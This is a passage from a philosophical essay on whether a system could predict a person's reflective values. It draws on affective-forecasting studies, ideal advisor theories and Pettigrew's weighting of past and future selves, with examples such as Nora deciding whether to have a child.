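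Walsh and Ayton review two common explanations for the error. People may concentrate on the illness and forget the rest of their lives, or they may fail to imagine getting used to it. In earlier work that Walsh and Ayton describe, exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the error, while exercises that broadened people's focus had little effect. If the second explanation is right, predicting Nora's reaction to the first week with a newborn would reveal little about her tenth year as a parent unless the system also modelled how she would adapt.

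Nobody in the study developed kidney disease, so the patients' average of 6.5 had to stand in for how participants would have felt. That average came from only ten people. Walsh and Ayton count it as an advantage that participants could not reinterpret the scale after falling ill, but the patients could have done so. Some of them may have meant that life was good for someone on dialysis. The average also doesn't show how the patients came to be content. Someone who used to live for travel might be happy because she has stopped caring about it, or because she has found a way to travel with the illness.

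People expect some conditions to be worse than they are, but Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, a review for an institute that studies well-being, argues that they underestimate how bad problems are when those problems are hard to imagine and hard to get used to. These most likely include mental illness and chronic pain. A system therefore could not correct everyone's forecasts simply by making them more optimistic.

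### Using a stranger's experience

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested how well people can predict their own reactions from someone else's. In their first experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, using the other woman's rating halved the error, although three-quarters of the participants thought the profile would be more useful.

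In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, expecting someone to use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types. The other half learned only how another student had felt on receiving the least flattering one. The researchers then assigned every student the least flattering type. Students who knew only about the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63 per cent less error than those who had read the descriptions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert attributes the results to people's mistaken belief that everyone is remarkably different from everyone else.

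These results are encouraging for a system that predicts from other people's reports. People tend to discount such reports, as Walsh and Ayton's participants did even when they had no other information, but a system could give them whatever weight had worked best in the past. However, the experiments were small and tested brief feelings about events to which most people probably react alike, whereas reactions to parenthood vary much more. The women who supplied the ratings had even met the same men. Neither experiment tested whether a stranger's report would help someone predict her later values.

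### Predicting values after a life change

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine in advance. They collected studies that compared people's forecasts of how happy they would be after an event with the happiness of people who had been through it. They then sorted the events into transformative ones, such as a serious disease, and ordinary ones, such as a football match. The forecasts were inaccurate for both kinds, and no worse for the transformative ones.

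This counts against the view that transformation makes happiness unusually hard to forecast. But the two kinds of event might differ systematically in other ways, and the comparison assumes they don't. For example, a football result is forgotten within days, while a diagnosis can affect someone for decades, which gives them more time to get used to it. Happiness is also a poor measure of personal transformation, as the example of the boring but happy father shows.

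Of the studies described so far, Molouki and colleagues' work with graduating students comes closest to testing how well people predict their values after a life change. The students rated the same ten values before and after leaving college, and their values changed more than they had predicted. But all the students were about to graduate, so the researchers could not separate the effect of graduating from the effect of four months passing. Graduation is also less likely than parenthood or migration to be epistemically transformative.

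A better test for Nora's purposes would record the values of several thousand people without children, predict each person's later values, and measure them again ten years later, when some would have children. The same design would work for people considering emigration. But researchers would still see each person's later values either with children or without, never both. People who have children may already differ from those who don't, for example by being more attached to family life, so researchers couldn't use the later values of childless people to tell what the parents would have valued without children. Statisticians can adjust for differences they have measured, but they can't randomly assign people to become parents. A system could therefore do well in tests on both groups and still be wrong about how Nora's values would differ depending on whether she had children.

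### Changing moral choices

A system might learn Nora's values from her choices, but those choices can vary even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how much they vary by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had been waiting and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a different order each time so that people would not remember them. The results are for the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

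For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient each participant chose most often and counted how often that participant chose the other patient. Participants did so 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Tossing a coin for every choice would give about 34 to 38 per cent over six to ten repetitions, since one side usually comes up more often by chance. Participants' choices were therefore far from random, but not very consistent on the hardest pairs. Participants were less consistent when the considerations on each side were more evenly balanced, and when they took more of the patients' features into account.

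Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. A person's models differed slightly more the further apart the sessions were. The researchers then divided the participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on each kind of stability.

| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
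|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also simplified, but from a more complex starting point |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Continued to weigh many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained two kinds of small neural network on each participant's own choices, and a language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices together. One network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom row of the table than for those in the top row. With GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the networks in every group. For the bottom group, predictions also became less accurate as people made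 more choices after the session used for training. This happened with models trained on three of the four sessions they tested.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than the language models of 2026, so its error rate doesn't indicate how accurate a current model could be. But even the best model cannot predict random variation in a person's choices. If Nora chooses patient A 80 per cent of the time and patient B otherwise, for no detectable reason, the best forecast is always A, and it will be wrong one time in five.

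But if she has changed her mind, a good model should learn her new view. Keswani and colleagues could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide to what they value, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. The researchers conclude that choices alone will not distinguish these explanations, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

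The study covered days rather than years, used imaginary patients, and did not test whether the models still worked after a major event in someone's life. A model that matches Nora's answers for two weeks may not predict her answers after ten years of raising a child. To find out, researchers would have to train a model before the birth, leave it unchanged, and compare its predictions with her answers years later. Software that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would choose has the same problem, because living with the illness may have changed what the patient wants.

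### The missing test for reflective values

In all of these studies, researchers compare predictions with what people later reported, remembered or chose. Nobody has observed the values of a fully reflective person, so researchers have no examples for checking predictions of those values, however much data they collect about ordinary lives.

Researchers can still test predictions about shorter processes of reflection. For example, they could give people accurate information about childcare, a week to think and a chance to question parents, and then compare the values people end up with to those a system had predicted. Success would be evidence that the system has a good model of how people respond to information and argument. If it also did well over a month and then a year, it would be reasonable to put some trust in its predictions for two years. Trust should decline as the imagined process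 gets longer or stranger, because errors can build up. If each stage of reflection depends on the one before, and a system predicts each stage correctly 95 per cent of the time, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting all of twenty stages right. The errors would matter less if people tended to reach the same values from different starting points, but it is unknown whether full reflection would have that effect.

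Correctly predicting the values people actually come to hold is only limited evidence that a system can predict what they would value after reflection. If a system correctly predicts that Nora will lose interest in her friends in the year after having a child, it may have modelled only the effects of exhaustion, and not what she would value after rest and careful thought. A failed prediction can be just as hard to interpret. If a system expects someone to become more generous on reflection, but a bad year makes her less generous, the system may still be right about the effect reflection would have had.

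With enough data, a system could justifiably tell Nora what values people like her tend to hold after ten years of parenthood and how often such predictions are wrong. That track record would not justify claiming that she would hold these values after full reflection.

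## Could one fully informed version of a person judge every life she might lead?

Nobody can observe the fully reflective Nora, but the ideal advisors described in moral philosophy are meant to be very like her. What Nora's advisor wanted for the actual Nora would determine what is good for her. The advisor would know both life with a child and life without one, and would compare them from a single point of view. A system that extrapolated Nora's values would then have a definite answer to predict, even if predicting it was hard.

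### From desires to advice

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the steps that lead to this theory. The simplest view is that whatever a person desires is good for him. This fails when someone wants a drug only because he doesn't know its long-term effects, so the next version counts what he would desire if he knew them. Knowing the facts may still not be enough, because he also has to understand them. Even to choose between two films, he needs to know how each would affect him. Defenders of the theory therefore gave the informed self a better understanding, experience of every life open to him, and skill at finding the means to his ends.

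By this stage the informed self has little in common with the actual one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self would happily spend an evening on a hard problem, but this does not make it a good evening for the labourer. Information can also remove a need that the actual self still has. An informed self who knows when every film starts has no wish to look up the times, but her actual self would benefit from doing so.

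Peter Railton's 1986 formulation deals with both cases by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie's informed self knows that clear liquids would help, and so wants Lonnie to want them. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and recovers, he may gradually come to want them whenever he feels this way.

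Lonnie is much like Fred with his two boxes, because he wants to feel better throughout and lacks only a fact. For harder comparisons, the theory relies on a test that Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces to John Stuart Mill. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her. Sobel explains the need for acquaintance by describing a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. She might cleanse her palate between flavours, check that she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions help her respond to what each ice cream is really like, without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. To respond to whole lives in this way, an advisor needs to know what it is like to live them, and Paul says the present Nora lacks that knowledge.

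### Sympathy and obtuseness

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an advisor with this knowledge of very different lives could not compare them. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article also starts from ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them.

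Suppose Clare runs a small theatre company and could still become either a sympathetic person or an obtuse one. In the sympathetic life, she notices when a remark has hurt an actor and lies awake over it. People bring her their troubles, and a few of them become friends for life. In the obtuse life, she tells people what is wrong with their work and doesn't notice how they take it. She sleeps well, stages more plays, and thinks her friendships are perfectly good.

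To know what the sympathetic life is like, Clare's advisor has to feel that other people's distress calls for a response. She also has to know what it is like for that distress not to register with her, since this is much of what makes the obtuse life easy. If she considers the obtuse life while she is sympathetic, she will see the many people Clare has hurt, but if she sets her sympathy aside, the sympathetic life will look like decades of needless worry. She could alternate between the two characters, but then her preference would alternate too. In Norlin's summary of Rosati, an advisor who could appreciate both lives would be so "chameleon-like" that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

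As Norlin points out, Rosati shows that attempts to imagine such an advisor run into trouble, but does not prove that she is impossible. Some real people have been both callous and kind. A woman who was callous at twenty and kind at forty may remember her callousness well and be sure that kindness is better. But a soldier whom war has made callous can remember being kind, and he may be just as sure that he is better off now. Both have experienced the two characters, and they disagree because they acquired them in a different order.

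### One life after another

David Sobel had turned this problem of order into an objection a year before Rosati's article. His objection assumes that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If Clare's advisor leads the sympathetic life first and begins the obtuse one with her memories intact, she will know what she is failing to notice and feel guilty, or perhaps defiant, about it. A Clare who had always been obtuse would feel neither. Reversing the order would distort her experience of the sympathetic life instead. An ice-cream taster can wait for one flavour to fade before trying the next, but the effects of living a certain way for forty years do not fade as a flavour does.

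Amnesia might keep each life from affecting how the advisor experiences the next. She would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end, so she would experience each life as Clare would have. But she can't compare the lives until her memories return, and then she remembers every life at once. Suddenly recalling the obtuse life alongside decades of close friendship may be so unlike living it that she can no longer tell how good it was. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane doesn't clearly help, because a mind that could go through this unharmed might be too unlike Clare's to set a standard for her.

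Two more of Sobel's objections do not depend on amnesia. The advisor's outlook would change over time, so there would be many advisors, and choosing the one from a particular moment looks arbitrary. Ordinary people also disagree with their earlier and later selves, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. An advisor used to a far better existence might also conclude that the actual Clare would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of her life after an accident had damaged her mind. Yudkowsky traces this last worry to a known quirk of human judgement. People rate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and they feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as an equal gain. Such ratings lead to inconsistent preferences, so a procedure that made someone's preferences consistent would have to rate the outcomes themselves instead. An advisor whose preferences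 had been made consistent in this way would not see Clare's life as a terrible loss compared with her own. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about loss, but it does not address the order in which the advisor lived the lives.

Sobel's assumption that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them is open to doubt. Like a visitor to the Mystery Closet, an advisor could learn from testimony that both of Clare's lives were good. She would find it much harder to learn which was better, because each Clare would say she was glad of her own life.

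Sobel has since become more hopeful. In a review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection, *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble describes two possible solutions that Sobel now finds tempting. The advisor might compare possible lives two at a time, so that no single mind would have to hold them all. Or the theory might do without comparisons and give each life a score, such as 74 per cent, for how far the person's preferences are satisfied within it. Bramble doubts that comparing pairs would produce a reasonably detailed ranking. He also doubts that a person's preferences about her own life carry much authority when she knows little about the alternatives.

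Clare's example supports these doubts, since the trouble arises even though she has only two lives to compare. Scoring each life separately avoids the comparison but biases the result towards the life in which she wants less. The obtuse Clare wants good plays and a full night's sleep, and she usually gets both, so she might score 90 per cent. The sympathetic Clare also wants the people around her to be happy, and since they often aren't, she might score 70.

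### Whether the actual person would care

Rosati's other objection is that even if the advisor reached a verdict, the actual person might have no reason to care about it. On Rosati's view, nothing can be good for someone unless it connects with what she cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes a similar intuition to desire-based theories in general, namely that the goals by which we judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own. Clare's advisor needs empathy to understand how bluntness affects Clare's friends. If Clare has no empathy, she may not care that an empathetic version of herself would want her to be gentler. Norlin compares this to the case of a person who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

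Don Loeb made a related complaint in the same year. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes Loeb's remark that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how his motives, "even his motivations for the subject", could be relevant to that person's good. The quoted phrase is directed at Railton's move from what the informed self wants for himself to what he would advise the actual person. The labourer's mathematical self is no more like the labourer when he thinks about the labourer's evening instead of his own. Loeb also made the practical objection that learning enough about every possible life would take many lifetimes. A fast simulation might make this possible, but an advisor who remembered hundreds of lifetimes would be even less like the person she was advising.

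Railton's formulation also depends on an unstated assumption that the informed self wishes the actual self well. As Shemmer says, John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of malice. The theory cannot simply require him to be benevolent, because a benevolent person aims at someone's good, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. The designers of an extrapolating system don't have to define a person's good in this way, but they would still have to specify what the simulated advisor wants for the real Clare. Two advisors with the same information could give her opposite advice if one respected her wish to be left alone and the other put her future friendships first.

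According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that a person can treat her fully informed self's view as authoritative, despite the gap between the two selves, as long as that view addresses the concerns that led her to seek it. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their fully informed selves wanted.

Beaulieu gives a fuller defence in the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati had objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the obtuse Clare sometimes wishes she were kinder, advice to be gentler appeals to a desire she already has, just as Fred's hope of hating nobody justified reducing his hatred in the extrapolation. Beaulieu also argues that becoming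 fully informed would change a person for the better, so the changes give her no reason to distrust the result.

The point about ideals is convincing when the person has the ideal. The claim that the changes are beneficial is harder to accept without knowing who judges the benefit. If Clare has never wished for empathy, her sympathetic self would consider acquiring it an improvement and her obtuse self would consider it a nuisance, and the advisor was supposed to settle which of them is right. Rosati also worries that so many alterations could introduce plainly repugnant traits. Learning from the inside what it is like to enjoy cruelty may change the advisor.

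### Settling for less information

Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories whose advisor knows everything about her options. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a more modest theory, in which the advisor knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli defends a theory of this modest kind, in which the preferences that count must be reasonably consistent and rest on accurate information about the available options. Both conditions come in degrees, and the amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice. Fumagalli regards the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities as untenable.

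The modest theory doesn't need a chameleon, and it handles Lonnie just as well as Railton's does. But Loeb objected that if the relevant information is limited to the science of a person's own day, what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lived. For example, no scientist in 1830 knew that water carries cholera, so a Londoner's informed preferences would have given him no reason to avoid a contaminated well. An extrapolating system can reduce this problem by supplying all the facts it has.

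It is harder to specify what an informed person should know from experience. Nora is capable of knowing what it is like to raise a child, because she could have one, but if Paul is right, she can't know it while she stays childless. The phrase "capable of knowing" therefore fits both an informed Nora who is a mother and has this knowledge and an informed Nora who is childless and lacks it.

Fumagalli discusses an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel that would at least expose the problem. They count one option as better for someone only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Her choices may vary with features of the situation that don't affect her welfare, such as the order of dishes on a menu. It is then indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Suppose, as before, that Nora would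 decide against children after ten years of reading and in favour of them after ten years of raising one. If her designers treat the difference between those histories as irrelevant to her welfare, like the order of a menu, the approach gives no answer, and there may be none. If they think that a childless person misunderstands what she is turning down, Nora's choice after reading rests on a mistake, and her choice after raising a child stands. The designers have to decide between these views before they can use the method.

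### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson examined whether these objections also defeat CEV when it is applied to one person. They suggest replacing the single advisor with a group, adapting a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of Nora that start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament and vote, and trade votes, on what the actual Nora should do.

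A parliament avoids several of these difficulties. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia or two incompatible characters, and members can vote on disagreements between earlier and later selves. Muehlhauser and Williamson also argue that a parliament has a different purpose from an ideal advisor theory. The theory is an account of what makes something good for a person, so one plainly wrong verdict counts heavily against it. A parliament is a method for finding out what is good for her, and can be worth using even if it sometimes errs. They acknowledge that no member could compare her life with all the others. They also warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members selected at random would be insane.

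Careful selection is therefore part of their proposal, but in Nora's case the outcome depends almost entirely on the selection. Suppose the system simulates twelve Noras, of whom four stay childless and eight have children at various ages and in various numbers. If each votes for her own kind of life, parenthood wins by eight to four. If the designers had simulated eight childless careers and four ways of being a mother, parenthood would have lost by the same margin. Giving each side six seats would produce a tie, and it would also treat having children as the difference between lives that matters most. Allocating seats in proportion to how likely Nora is to lead each life would be circular, because how likely she is to have a child depends on her decision, and she is waiting for the parliament's vote before making it.

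Trading votes helps when members care about different things. The mothers might give way on which city to live in if the others give way on how much to save. It is less useful for deciding whether Nora should have a first child, since there is no option between having one and not having one.

The voters may not even favour their own lives. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who would prefer to be unmarried if she married, and married if she stayed single. A parliament made up mostly of her married selves would vote against the wedding, and one made up mostly of her single selves would vote for it. *On the limits of idealized values* also mentions negotiation and betting between representatives of different perspectives, but these have the same problem because somebody must still choose the representatives.

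### Letting the present self judge

Yudkowsky answers Sobel by keeping a single judge. He questions whether the correct verdict on a life is the one a person would give after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want a machine to treat that predictable craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer an extrapolation that models how his present values judge future experiences. Those values can include some concern for whether his future desires are fulfilled, but he does not want the craving to count as strongly as it would for the addict. He admits that this moves Sobel's problem more than it solves it, since somebody still has to work out how a procedure could represent his care for his future selves without adopting their urges.

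The proposal gives Nora a judge with a settled character, and it handles the heroin case well. Her present values give her plenty of reasons to object to addiction, which damages people's health and crowds out the other things they care about. Those values do not automatically rule out parenthood, even though a mother's attachment to her child is also a powerful motive that Nora now lacks. She may notice that many parents endorse their attachment when they are calm and rested, while many addicts wish they could be rid of their addiction. If she already cares about that difference, she can welcome parenthood and still refuse heroin.

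The proposal works less well when a person's present values have no connection to the new one. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and is about to turn on the radio for some dull news, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that David has never listened to music but would love it if he did. If what is good for him depends on his present desires, the festival would do him no good, which seems wrong about people who discover music late. If it depends on the desires of an idealized David who loves music, the actual David receives advice unconnected to anything he feels. Zhuang raises this dilemma against Railton, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's proposal, which relies on present desires and so risks overlooking the value music would have for David.

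Shemmer shows how much a rule of this kind could exclude. He considers an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that his information permitted but did not require. This self would like the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to do so. Shemmer therefore restricts the informed self's advice to wishes that the actual person could reasonably adopt on learning of them. The advisor can still warn someone that his glass contains petrol instead of gin, since the person already wants to stay alive. But if the person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and his advisor has discovered vanilla, the advisor cannot justify recommending it unless it serves a goal the person already has. Shemmer thinks that this restricted version is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, and that it falls well short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

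Shemmer rejects the reply that the person already wants to enjoy his food, because a desire-based theory aims to explain enjoyment in terms of desire and so cannot take it for granted. A system that is only trying to help someone doesn't need to explain enjoyment, so it could recommend vanilla because he likes sweet things. It might be able to help David in a similar way if he has ever been moved by a voice or a rhythm. But if Clare is obtuse and takes no interest in how other people feel, the system may find nothing similar to build on. If it judges her possible lives by her present values, it will tend to endorse the character she already has. It will find that the sympathetic life brings a lot of lost sleep and very little in return if she is obtuse now, and that obtuseness does a lot of harm if she is already sympathetic.

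Clare's present values might include a wish to find out what is worth caring about, as many people's do. This wish would allow her to defer to a later self who had learned something she has not, but she would still have to decide which later self that was. The sympathetic Clare believes she has learned to notice people, the obtuse Clare believes she has learned not to fuss over them, and the heroin addict may believe he has learned what pleasure is. The present Clare can use only her own values to tell learning from mere change, and those values may be what she needs to correct.

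## When values before and after a change conflict, which should decide?

Suppose a system could predict without error what a person would value after each choice open to her, and how strongly. She would still have to decide which values to follow if her present values favoured staying as she is and the values she would gain by changing favoured the change.

Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions are of this kind. Her essay describes someone who makes one as well as anyone could. He gathers all the information he can get, makes sure his desires are consistent, and picks the option that best satisfies them. The decision then changes his beliefs and desires in ways that Ullmann-Margalit thinks he cannot know beforehand. Even if he could predict these changes perfectly, he would still have to use his current values to choose a life that he will live with different ones.

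Breaking such a decision into small, reversible steps can make it less daunting. Ullmann-Margalit's examples are living with a partner before marrying and teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. This is sensible, but the trial may change the person who has to judge it. Someone who has lived abroad will assess the move by values partly formed there. She may end up drifting, Ullmann-Margalit's term for making small choices and seeing only in retrospect that they determined the course of one's life.

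Perhaps a person should go by her current values. Villiger reports that standard decision theory works this way, so changing preferences pose no special difficulty for it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, raise the alternative of deferring in part to preferences she expects to have. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example that shows why she might defer to them. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it at ninety, so it would be odd for him to pay.

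A defender of present values can reply that Erik only wants trips that he will enjoy when he takes them. His desire to visit the theme park depends on his still having it when he goes, so it gives him no reason to buy a ticket if he will have lost it by then. But many of the values people care about most do not depend on their continuing to hold them. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong wants it abolished even if he later stops thinking so.

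### The Russian who expected to lose his ideals

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he later asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

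People usually think that someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. One exception is when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one. The friend can refuse because craving has clouded the smoker's judgement. But the Russian in middle age is calm and thinks clearly. Parfit argues that if his wife must still keep her promise, it must be because the man she made it to is in some sense not the man now asking her to break it.

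Parfit supports this with the view that a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. Nations survive in a similar way. Historians can treat Anglo-Saxon England and medieval England as one nation or as two successive ones, depending on how much they think changed between them. The wife can likewise regard her husband as the later self of the man she married. Parfit thinks this view makes her attitude more plausible but does not prove her right.

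Readers who want her to refuse may also be influenced by sympathy for the young man's cause. In a reversed case, a young landowner thinks it would be shameful to give away his family's estates. Fearing that he will turn socialist, he makes his wife promise to stop him if he ever tries to give the land to the peasants. Twenty years later he is a socialist and asks her to release him from the promise. His connections to his younger self are just as weak as the first man's, yet many readers who wanted the first wife to refuse will want this one to agree. If so, they are judging partly by which ideals are better, and a forecast of how a man's ideals will change does not include that judgement.

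### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew began thinking about changing values while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Some of his friends had come to value time with a new child more than time with their friends, and he thought the same might happen to him. He proposes that someone in this position should think of himself as a group of his past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group, much as a chief executive decides for a company.

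Pettigrew rejects three simpler proposals. The first is to decide only by the values a person will have later, which would give her present values too little weight. The second is to decide only by her wishes about which values to have, but those wishes could then overrule everything else she cares about. The third is to have everyone decide by the single correct set of values, but he finds it implausible that such a set exists.

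His own rule is a weighted sum. For each possible future, the person takes the value that each of her selves in that future gives to her life in it. She multiplies each value by a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and sums the results. If she isn't sure which future a choice will lead to, she takes the expected value of these totals. She makes the choice with the highest result. When a decision involves no change of values, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary decision theory.

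Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has been offered a job as a conservation officer and a place in police training. With her current values, the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But research suggests that police training leads people to value conformity more, and if that happened to Aneri, she would be happy as a police officer. Suppose a perfect forecast gives these ratings.

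| Choice | Aneri's present rating | Her later rating of the life she chose |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 2 | 9 |

For simplicity, this calculation leaves out Aneri's past selves. If *w* is the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on her later self, conservation scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6, whatever the weights. The police job scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*, which beats conservation only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights the police job scores 5.5 and she should choose conservation, but with a weight of 0.4 on her present self it scores 6.2 and she should join the police. Two systems with the same perfect forecast could therefore give her opposite advice if they weighted her present and later selves differently.

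### Putting two selves on one scale

The result also depends on how the system measures the changed Aneri's values. Suppose it halves all the ratings Aneri would give as a police officer, so that she rates her life at 4.5 instead of 9. The police job then scores 2*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*), which is never more than 4.5, so no choice of weights can make it score higher than conservation.

Nothing in the forecast rules out halving the numbers. A standard way to measure how much someone values an outcome is to find out what risks she would take for it. The researcher picks any two numbers, such as 10 and 0, for the best and worst outcomes that person can think of. Suppose she finds life as an officer exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Then that life is at 9 on the scale. If the researcher had picked 5 and 0, it would be at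 4.5. Both scales represent the same choices about the same risks, but mixing them is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures.

Pettigrew objects to solving this problem by giving every self a scale from 0 to 1, with her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, because people could then change the value of their lives just by using their imaginations. He describes Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each one becomes the new bottom of his scale and pushes everything else up, so his rating for a lemon ice cream rises although he likes it no more than before.

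Another approach is to look for things that Aneri values equally before and after the change. For example, she may always like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla by the same amount. This helps to fix the size of the units on the two scales, but not where the scales start, which matters here. If the system subtracts 3 from every rating Aneri would give as an officer, the gaps between those ratings stay the same. But she now rates her life as an officer at 6 instead of 9, and the police job can no longer beat conservation at any weight. In a choice between two outcomes for the same unchanging people, the subtraction would lower both totals equally and make no difference. Here it lowers only one total, because Aneri has an officer's values in only one of her two futures.

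Pettigrew's solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares a change in how much Aneri values one outcome with the difference in how much she now values two outcomes. Suppose that, on her present scale, she rates a post in her favourite forest at 8 and unemployment at 1. If her rating for police patrols would rise by that same 7-point gap, it would go from 2 to 9. Suppose a similar comparison shows that her rating for desk duty would go from 1 to 5. These two later ratings fix her whole later scale, because her attitudes to gambles then determine where everything else falls. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences, not sense how strong a desire is in absolute terms.

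The comparisons are still hard to make. Before her training, Aneri does not have an officer's values to compare with her own. Afterwards she has to remember how much she used to care about things, and the students Molouki and colleagues surveyed remembered changing less than they had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul (2022) doubts that such comparisons are meaningful, and evidence on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that making them is difficult. A system could predict exactly what comparisons Aneri would make as an officer, but if she would make different ones before her training, the system would need another reason to choose one set over the other.

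### How much each self should count

Even with a common scale, someone has to choose how much weight to give each self's values. Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on this choice, and thinks the limits that do exist are closer to moral requirements. He offers considerations a person might want to take into account. Most come from Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves they are more closely connected to, for example through shared memories.

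Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can have ugly results. Imagine a woman who lives under an oppressive government and rates her life there at 2, as she always has. She could become an activist, which would improve conditions slightly, and all her selves would then rate her life at 3. Or she could change nothing and teach herself to love the regime. Her past and present selves would still rate her life at 2, but her future self would rate it at 9. With equal weights, activism averages 3 and learning to love the regime averages about 4.3. Pettigrew finds this result intolerable. He notes that even in less sinister circumstances, people accuse someone of selling out if they trade their values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

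Pettigrew's remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the person's present ones, at least on the matters at stake in the decision. He applies this to Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If the weights ignored this difference in values, the older Fernando's preference would always decide the matter if it were strong enough. Pettigrew instead gives that preference less weight as it becomes more extreme.

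The remedy protects bad values as well as good ones. Consider a man who despises foreigners and knows that a year working abroad would cure him of it. Because the change would be large, the values of his future, tolerant self get little weight in deciding whether he should go. Pettigrew doesn't require these weights, so the man could give his tolerant self more, but he is unlikely to want to. If he already wished to change, his present values would give him a reason to go. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who cares only about serious things but would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. Giang's present values support spending more time with her, just as Fred's hope of hating nobody supported reducing his hatred.

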